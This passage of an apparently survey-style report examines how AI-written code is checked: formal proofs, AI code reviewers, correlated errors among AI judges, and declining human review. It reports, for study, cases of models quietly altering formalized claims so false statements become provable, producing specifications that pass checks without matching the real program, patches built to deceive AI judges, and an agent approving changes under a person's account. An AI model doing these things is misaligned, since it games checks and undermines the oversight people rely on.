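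Models do much worse at writing the statements. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. It also cites a study of Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, in which specifications written by models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

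A false claim can get a valid proof if its meaning changes when it is formalized. In one example, researchers asked a model to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model wrote the claim in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version was provable. The researchers found such silent changes in every specially trained model they tested, and the models that were best at formalizing correct statements made the most changes.

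In software, a proof can also be about the wrong program. If a model reads the source code and writes its own formal description, the proof applies only to that description. In one benchmark, Claude had to describe how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. It returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

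Tolmach and Klaus still think the method is excellent for finding bugs. The head of Claude Code had a model formalize one of Anthropic's software packages, which led to 16 pull requests with fixes. A bug found this way is real even if the formal description is faulty elsewhere, because an engineer can reproduce it in the actual program.

A faithful statement can still leave out something people wanted. The shop in the earlier example could have proved that its sales report includes each of the month's orders exactly once, and it would still have paid its suppliers twice for the last day. To catch the error, somebody would have had to specify how the payments should work and include the old script in the system being verified.

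### Compilers, chips and unverified parts

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for the processor. A proof about the source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates it, and Keles points out that compilers have many bugs. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the same kind of proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

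These proofs still depend on a description of the processor. Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library written entirely by language models, includes formal descriptions of six processor families and, for each routine, a proof that it computes the right result under the relevant description. If the description of an instruction is wrong or a chip is faulty, the program can fail even though the proof is valid.

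Software also has parts that nobody tried to verify. The blog kirancodes.me discusses lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten agents wrote and proved correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that a programmer used Claude to attack lean-zip and found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs. The attack found two bugs outside the proofs, one in the software that runs Lean programs and one in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified.

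Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved and what they assumed. The Ethereum Foundation's review names both for the system it examined. The assumptions include the correctness of Lean's kernel, of the tool that extracted the formal model from the code, and of the translation of the official RISC-V specification into Lean.

### Having people review only the specification

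The usual response to these problems is to have people review the specification and the kernel check everything else. For Signal, this greatly reduced the amount people had to read. The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, or one line in 250. An agent wrote the specifications with guidance from people, who approved the result. The processor description can also be used for other programs, so reviewers don't have to start again each time.

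But reading 26,000 lines carefully, at 300 lines an hour, would still take almost 90 hours, and the text is harder to read than ordinary code. When the company Succinct used Claude to formalize a cryptography paper, the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them. As proofs take less effort to produce, reviewing the definitions and statements makes up a growing share of the work.

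People can test a specification as well as a program. An engineer can check whether the sorting specification rejects functions known to be wrong, such as one that returns an empty list or drops duplicates. If a theorem has an assumption, its author can be required to give an example that satisfies it, which is impossible for 3ˣ = 5 in the natural numbers. If the formal model can run, Tolmach and Klaus suggest feeding the same generated inputs to the model and the real program and comparing the results. This can find disagreements with little effort, but it doesn't prove that the two always agree.

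## AI systems as reviewers of AI work

Most work comes with only a request in ordinary language, without the expected result needed for a test or the formal statement needed for a proof. Someone therefore has to read the work to judge it, and that reader is now often an AI system.

### From rubrics to investigation

The simplest AI reviewers score work against a rubric, a list of criteria. The Claude judge that counts successful coding sessions at Anthropic works roughly this way. A rubric suits large volumes of work, but the judge still has to interpret the criteria in each case.

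Other judges compare the work with a reference, such as a correct answer or a known outcome. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human's choice had room for improvement, so the figures don't compare models with researchers in general. New code usually has no known outcome to compare it with.

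A reviewer can also critique a change by reading it and listing the problems, as the shop's AI reviewer did when it warned about empty months. If it has tools, it can investigate by opening other files, searching the codebase and running the program. At the shop, a reviewer that searched for everything touching the payment file might have found the old script.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's reviewer is the investigating kind. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained it as part of its coding model, Codex. It reads every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

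Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it leaves out other code that depends on those lines. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

Even a well-informed reviewer needs a confidence threshold for commenting. Developers who ask for every possible issue get more real bugs but also many false alarms, and asking only for serious, certain bugs reduces both. OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

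When OpenAI trains a model to write code, its priorities are the reverse of those for a deployed reviewer. It wants the automated graders that score the model's attempts to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no developer has to read them. The graders can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to work out what a developer wanted from an incomplete description. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs, because a model that learns to score well with an over-sensitive grader may start to write overly cautious or stylised code.

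The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. These rates don't measure recall, and they are only a rough guide to precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or change harmless code because that is quicker than arguing.

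OpenAI measured recall separately, on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer being tested found a good share of the serious ones with far fewer tokens than writing the code takes. But it consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and a smaller token budget reduced its recall more on Codex's code. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Another possible reason is that the same underlying model wrote and reviewed Codex's code.

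### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as a formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that a real find saves 60 minutes, that checking any comment takes 10, and that a false alarm costs another 5 in distraction. If p is the chance that the comment is right, its value in minutes is

60p − 10 − 5(1 − p) = 65p − 15.

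This is positive when p is above 15/65, or about 23%. The check in the table near the start of this report had a precision of 60%, so an average comment would have saved developers a net 24 minutes. When the agents improved, its precision fell to 20%, and an average comment would have taken developers 2 minutes more than it saved.

How likely a warning must be to be right before it is worth raising depends heavily on how much time it would save. If a bug in the payment code would take ten hours to clean up, a warning is worth raising even if it is only 2.5% likely to be right. A comment that saves 5 minutes is never worth raising, even when the reviewer is certain, because checking it takes 10 minutes. OpenAI gives the example of a typo in somebody's personal research notebook. The company lets developers set the balance with written instructions for each project or package.

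Checking a comment may take longer than ten minutes. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz describes several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong, and only after an hour's work did she find that Codex was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer's comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

The formula also has no term for bugs that the reviewer misses. A reviewer that never comments scores zero even if it lets serious bugs through, which is still higher than the score of a reviewer whose comments lose time. Trębacz reports that some developers already treat a clean review as a sign that the code is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past the reviewer. It says fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later, but gives no figures.

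### Bugs that people had missed

Anthropic's retrospective found that automated review, added to human review, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a commercial version of the company's internal system. Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, try to confirm each finding to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped people from logging in to a service.

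Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because engineers may ignore an incorrect finding without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still decides whether to approve the change.

The Linux kernel has a similar reviewer called Sashiko. It examines a patch in stages, with separate passes for memory use, security and concurrency. Later stages remove duplicates and discard concerns that the code contradicts. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, tested it on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that had later been fixed. It found 53%, up from the low thirties a couple of months earlier. Gushchin doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some build failures and performance problems are almost impossible to spot by reading code.

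False alarms are hard to count. The documentation in the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* puts the false alarm rate within 20%, based on a limited manual check, and says most of these alarms fall in a grey zone. It also warns that Sashiko may report different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice.

Sashiko's sample of 1,000 bugs includes only ones that human reviewers had missed, so people were certain to score zero. That is why the documentation says Sashiko is in some sense already above the human level. Anthropic's incidents also leave out every bug that people caught. Both results are good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to human review, but they can't show what would happen if it replaced the people. They also can't be ranked against each other, because Gushchin used ordinary bug fixes and Anthropic used only bugs that had caused incidents.

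### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Measuring both kinds of error requires some work known to be wrong and some known to be right. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 AI-written patches to Django that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. With the help of the stronger tests by Yu and colleagues, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each reviewer could read the whole project, run commands and write its own tests, but could not use the internet. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

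| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Higher effort settings caught more wrong patches, but the best setting still accepted 45% of them. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, review by Opus at high effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, at a cost of 12 cents.

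Accepting some of the 55 patches counted as wrong may be reasonable. A model judged that for 32 of them, the original bug report didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checks. No person confirmed these judgements, and the other 23 patches are too few to show clearly whether extra effort helps.

The reviewer, Opus, also seems to have seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the text of the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the new lines in those fixes. Knowing the fix didn't obviously help it review patches. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that relied on a remembered fix, compared with 46% in the others, although the patches in the first group may have been harder to judge.

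Another way to put more effort into review is to repeat it. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an OpenAI model read short Python functions written by a small Claude model, all of which had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight readings together caught 30%, but they also flagged 16% of the correct ones. Three groups of models read the functions, and 57 faulty ones were not flagged in any reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the specification did not determine the right answer. If they are right, a better reviewer working from the same specification would not have caught most of these faults.

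Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge reviewed security patches that, unlike those above, were designed to deceive it by looking safe. Its verdicts were right only 55.4% of the time on average. Trębacz also raises the risk that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer overlooks.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one missed. The main objection to having AI check AI is that models may share blind spots. A model that misreads a request when writing code may misread it the same way when reviewing the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 public pull requests with both an AI author and an AI reviewer, and in 84% of them one product did both jobs. A product can run several models, so the share reviewed by the model that wrote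 them is unknown. The study didn't measure whether the reviews were correct.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on the correlation between its misses and the first reviewer's. A correlation of 0 means that they miss faults independently, and with equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it applies equally to two reviewers that miss the same fault. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all faults, and r is the correlation, the share that both miss is

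m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, and their misses have correlation r, the share of faults that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21r. Independent reviewers would both miss 9% of the faults, but at a correlation of 0.6 this rises to about 22%. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 30, and the second catches about 8 of those at that correlation, compared with 21 if the two were independent.

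| Correlation of misses | Both miss, if each misses 30% | Both miss, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.26 | 14% | 8% |
| 0.36 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |

Researchers have found that models' errors are substantially correlated on several kinds of task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the number of independent votes that n judges with average correlation r are equivalent to, which here is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality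 would almost never agree on a wrong answer. On all three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Models also tend to make the same errors on questions with one correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

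Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. They also make fewer errors, so the number of faults they all miss can still fall. None of these four studies tested code review, where a reviewer has to find a fault instead of picking from a list of answers, so their correlations may not apply to it.

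### Judges that favour some answers

AI judges can also be biased in ways unrelated to whether the work is correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists three well-documented biases. Length bias means that an answer's length affects the verdict. Position bias means that the verdict depends on which of two answers came first, and showing the judge the pair again in reverse order will reveal it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family, even when they score against a rubric.

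Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer on merit. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that judges tend to be unsure on questions they got wrong themselves, and that an unsure judge often picks a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge still chose it. In repeats of four well-known studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance.

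That makes favouritism a smaller worry than the early studies suggested, but an impartial reviewer can still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the work. If neither model has the information that a payment system rounds to the nearest cent, the reviewer will pass code that rounds incorrectly, whoever it identifies as the author.

### Choosing a different model

One option is to have another company's model review the work. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that could not run the code then returned either the original or a corrected version.

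| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The figures are the share of final programs that passed hidden tests. Claude's review helped Codex a great deal, but Codex's review made Claude's work worse, breaking 13 correct programs and repairing 3 faulty ones. Using a different model as the reviewer was therefore not enough to ensure a gain. Claude, the stronger writer, was also better than Codex at reviewing Codex's drafts. Codex improved its own drafts too, so a model evidently doesn't repeat all of its mistakes on a second look. A developer with access to both models would have done best on these problems by using Claude's code without review, which also cost half as much as having Claude review Codex's code.

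In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. A lightweight outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

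Gorbett and colleagues separated the two effects more directly. They asked 15 models to judge true and false statements, and read the verdicts from both the models' answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The table of joint misses helps explain why. If each reviewer misses 30%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses by about 2 points, while lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 20% cuts them by about 7 points.

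A company choosing a second reviewer should first consider how many faults each candidate finds in the company's own code, and only then whether it comes from a different model family.

### Evidence from outside the models

Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. A crash will show up even if the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot. But the reviewer still chooses what to run, and the shop's reviewer could have run the sales report repeatedly without seeing the doubled payments. The reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues could also run code, and they still accepted many wrong patches. The study also cites work showing that checkers that run code and checkers that only read it have complementary strengths and do best together.

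A fixed program can take over some of the checking. Dong tested one that compares each number in a research report with the results file and the log it came from. It flagged all 49 reports where the three disagreed, and raised no false alarms. But it missed all 25 cases where the same false result appeared in all three, while an AI reviewer flagged 23 of those.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can reveal errors shared by two models when nobody knows the right answers. It asks both models about a statement and its opposite, for example whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because this looks the same as agreement on the truth.

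For properties that can be stated formally, a proof avoids the problem of shared blind spots more completely. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, has no training data in common with the model that wrote it. Shared blind spots can still affect the specification if one model writes it and a similar model reviews it.

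## Human approval and whether the approver understands

Many organisations still require a person to approve AI-written work after tests and AI reviewers have passed it. An approval can mean that somebody clicked a button, read the change, or understood it, and the record usually looks the same in all three cases. The shop's engineer understood the two changed lines, but not how they fitted into the payment process.

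### What a click proves

Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. Its technical lead describes the results in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). Between 3 and 16 October, the company merged 263 changes under this rule, excluding routine bot updates, and each had a valid approval. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji.

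Some of the agent's approvals relayed Manji's decisions, while others were decisions Manji had left to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, and the agents' saved transcripts aren't enough to tell.

In *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026), automation merged 54 pull requests, but a person had finished reviewing 33 of them before the merge. The log records who or what carried out each merge, but someone else may have decided on it.

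Even when a real person approves an action, they may not have checked it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so fewer manual approvals don't always mean less supervision.

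### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on how much people still review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set each engineer a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

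The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer covered rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, defined as human reviews with a written comment, fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

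These percentages don't show how much work the reviewers were doing, because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table applies the percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 later, with rounded figures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

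People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

A reviewer who approves silently may have read the work carefully and found nothing wrong. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers have interpreted light feedback as a sign of either trust or inattention. At this company, inattention seems likely to explain at least some of the silent approvals. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which should have given reviewers more to comment on.

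The company kept up with the higher volume by letting more work bypass its human reviewers. Careful review did not get faster. Among pull requests that received a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the volume rose.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

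These measures would miss many faults. A fault that nobody notices leads to neither a revert nor a fix, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. The researchers could not see which files a fix touched, so they could not match fixes to the changes that made them necessary. Two weeks is also too short to catch some faults. If the shop had merged its change on the 10th, the double payment would have come about three weeks later. Reverts and fixes are also poor measures of incidents and of code that works but is hard to maintain.

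The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so its experience may not be typical. But reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those asked, 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. Since the introduction of AI-assisted coding, this had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up, possibly because the people with the most to review were the most likely to use it.

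### Who reviews AI work in open source

In open-source projects, much AI-written work has no recorded human review, but the same is true of work by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects, then compared agents' and people's pull requests within projects that had both.

| Recorded review | Agents' work, all projects | Agents' work, shared projects | People's work, shared projects |
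|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as human work, so the 16% in the first column is less alarming than it looks. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The study counts a silent approval as no review, so the true rates of human review are probably higher.

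Human authors also skip review. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, someone other than the author approved 53% of people's pull requests for performance fixes and 35% of agents'. Of the unapproved pull requests, 61% of people's were merged anyway, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of agents'.

When people do review AI-generated code, they may work harder at it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

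Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more active contributors.

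By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, which suggests that each contributor received about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more. The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is imprecise because the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests, and the rest must include some AI-written code.

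Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the 2026 rate was about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues call the accounts "fleet operators", but they selected them by volume alone and did not check whether the accounts used AI.

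### What reviewers say they would accept

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries about changes that had already passed the automatic tests. The table shows how many would be likely to accept each kind of change without asking for further explanation.

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
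| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Login or security code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for reorganised code, where the reviewer has to believe that nothing else changed, and a passing test is weak evidence of that. Hardly anyone would accept a passing test as enough for security code, whoever wrote the change.

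Rahman and colleagues regard the gaps as upper bounds. The question about AI work always came second and mentioned human explanation, which may have prompted respondents to ask for more of it. People may also be stricter in a survey than they are at work when forty changes are waiting for approval.

Before starting a review, 42% of respondents looked for evidence that a known human would maintain the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), also based on 239 practitioners, found that they considered independent reasoning more important than tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve AI-written changes. But in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of reviewers said that at least half the time they met authors who could not explain or justify a change. One interviewee had asked authors about their choices and been told that "AI just did this and I left it like that".

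### Why supervising may not lead to understanding

Someone who directs an agent may know less about the resulting code than someone who wrote it by hand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method unaided, produced another with an AI chat tool, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted errors in the participant's two methods and in a prepared version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

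On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with AI, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chat tool and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The programs were short enough to work out from scratch, and the AI model was small, so the study can't show how large the gap would be for a whole system built by a current agent.

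Reviewing an agent's work seems to help people understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who reviewed each file an agent had edited understood their code better than those who accepted edits automatically. Careful people may be more likely to review each file, so reviewing may not explain the whole difference. The reviewers still understood less than the average person who had worked with a chatbot.

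Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a pull request usually takes more effort than approving it, because the reviewer has to say what is wrong and then read the next version.

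Supervisors may lose the skill they need for the job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe this problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) as "Oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that human judgement matters most in rare cases that demand deep familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for those cases. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about automation in 1983.

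The evidence for programmers is still limited. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a later test of understanding, especially if they had let the AI write the code. This shows that AI can hinder learning something new, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

### Comprehension audits

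Some researchers at AI laboratories already say they rarely read the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work to check whether those people understand it.

Each audit covers one contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, which may include hundreds of pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of weak review. They study the code and its history first, and tell the contributors only when they are ready to schedule the meeting, so that contributors have little time to study for it.

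The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. No one has to know everything, but someone in the group must be able to answer each important question. The required depth depends on the subject.

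| Required understanding | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, which nobody in the field can fully explain |

The auditors then grade the contribution. If they find a gap in something less critical, they give a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it. A serious gap in an important part means failure, and the organisation must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the contributors fix the problem. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. The audit does not affect individuals' performance reviews, because contributors who fear punishment would hide what they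 don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says the system leaves out any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The system could therefore select a version using scores that were never measured. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, so the team fails, even though its tests had passed and people had reviewed every pull request.

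In the second case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can list the possible causes and explain the decision to move on, but admits when questioned that they had no good reason to exclude the first result. The team passes, with a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously. The audit measures understanding, and people can understand their work well and still make a poor judgement.

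Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI laboratory, so it isn't known whether two auditors would give the same grade or whether the grades would predict faults. Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot of 22 audits that would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each. At that rate, a laboratory could audit only a small sample of its work. The main benefit might come from people outside the sample knowing that they could be audited next. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

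### Whether approvers need to understand

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval with sign-off by agents, based on test coverage, security scans and a record of the agents' reasoning. People would write the requirements and step in when an agent was unsure or the stakes were high. Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

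Supporters of this approach can argue that people already rely on things they don't understand. The shop's engineers have probably never read their database's source code, and few could explain how a processor works, but they trust both because both have worked well for years. If AI-written code also produces good results, it may not matter whether the person who approved it could explain it. The steady revert rates that He and colleagues found weakly support this argument.

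But a database has specialists who understand it, and millions of people have used it in the same form. A change that an agent wrote this morning has no such track record, and if the person who approved it doesn't understand it, possibly nobody does. Judging by results also requires somebody to know which results to check. At the shop, that meant checking the payments as well as the report.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until developers have shown that automated checks are adequate. They write about laboratories that use AI to build more AI, where a missed flaw can pass into the next model. This standard is reasonable for such work, and for anything that moves money, because the results may reveal a mistake too late to prevent harm. It would be excessive for changes that are easy to reverse.

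Even for critical systems, the audits require only that someone in the group understands each important part, not that every approver understands every line. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews had mattered when they compared a change with something outside the changed lines. At the shop, that would have meant comparing it with the old script.

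## Tracing experimental results to code and logs

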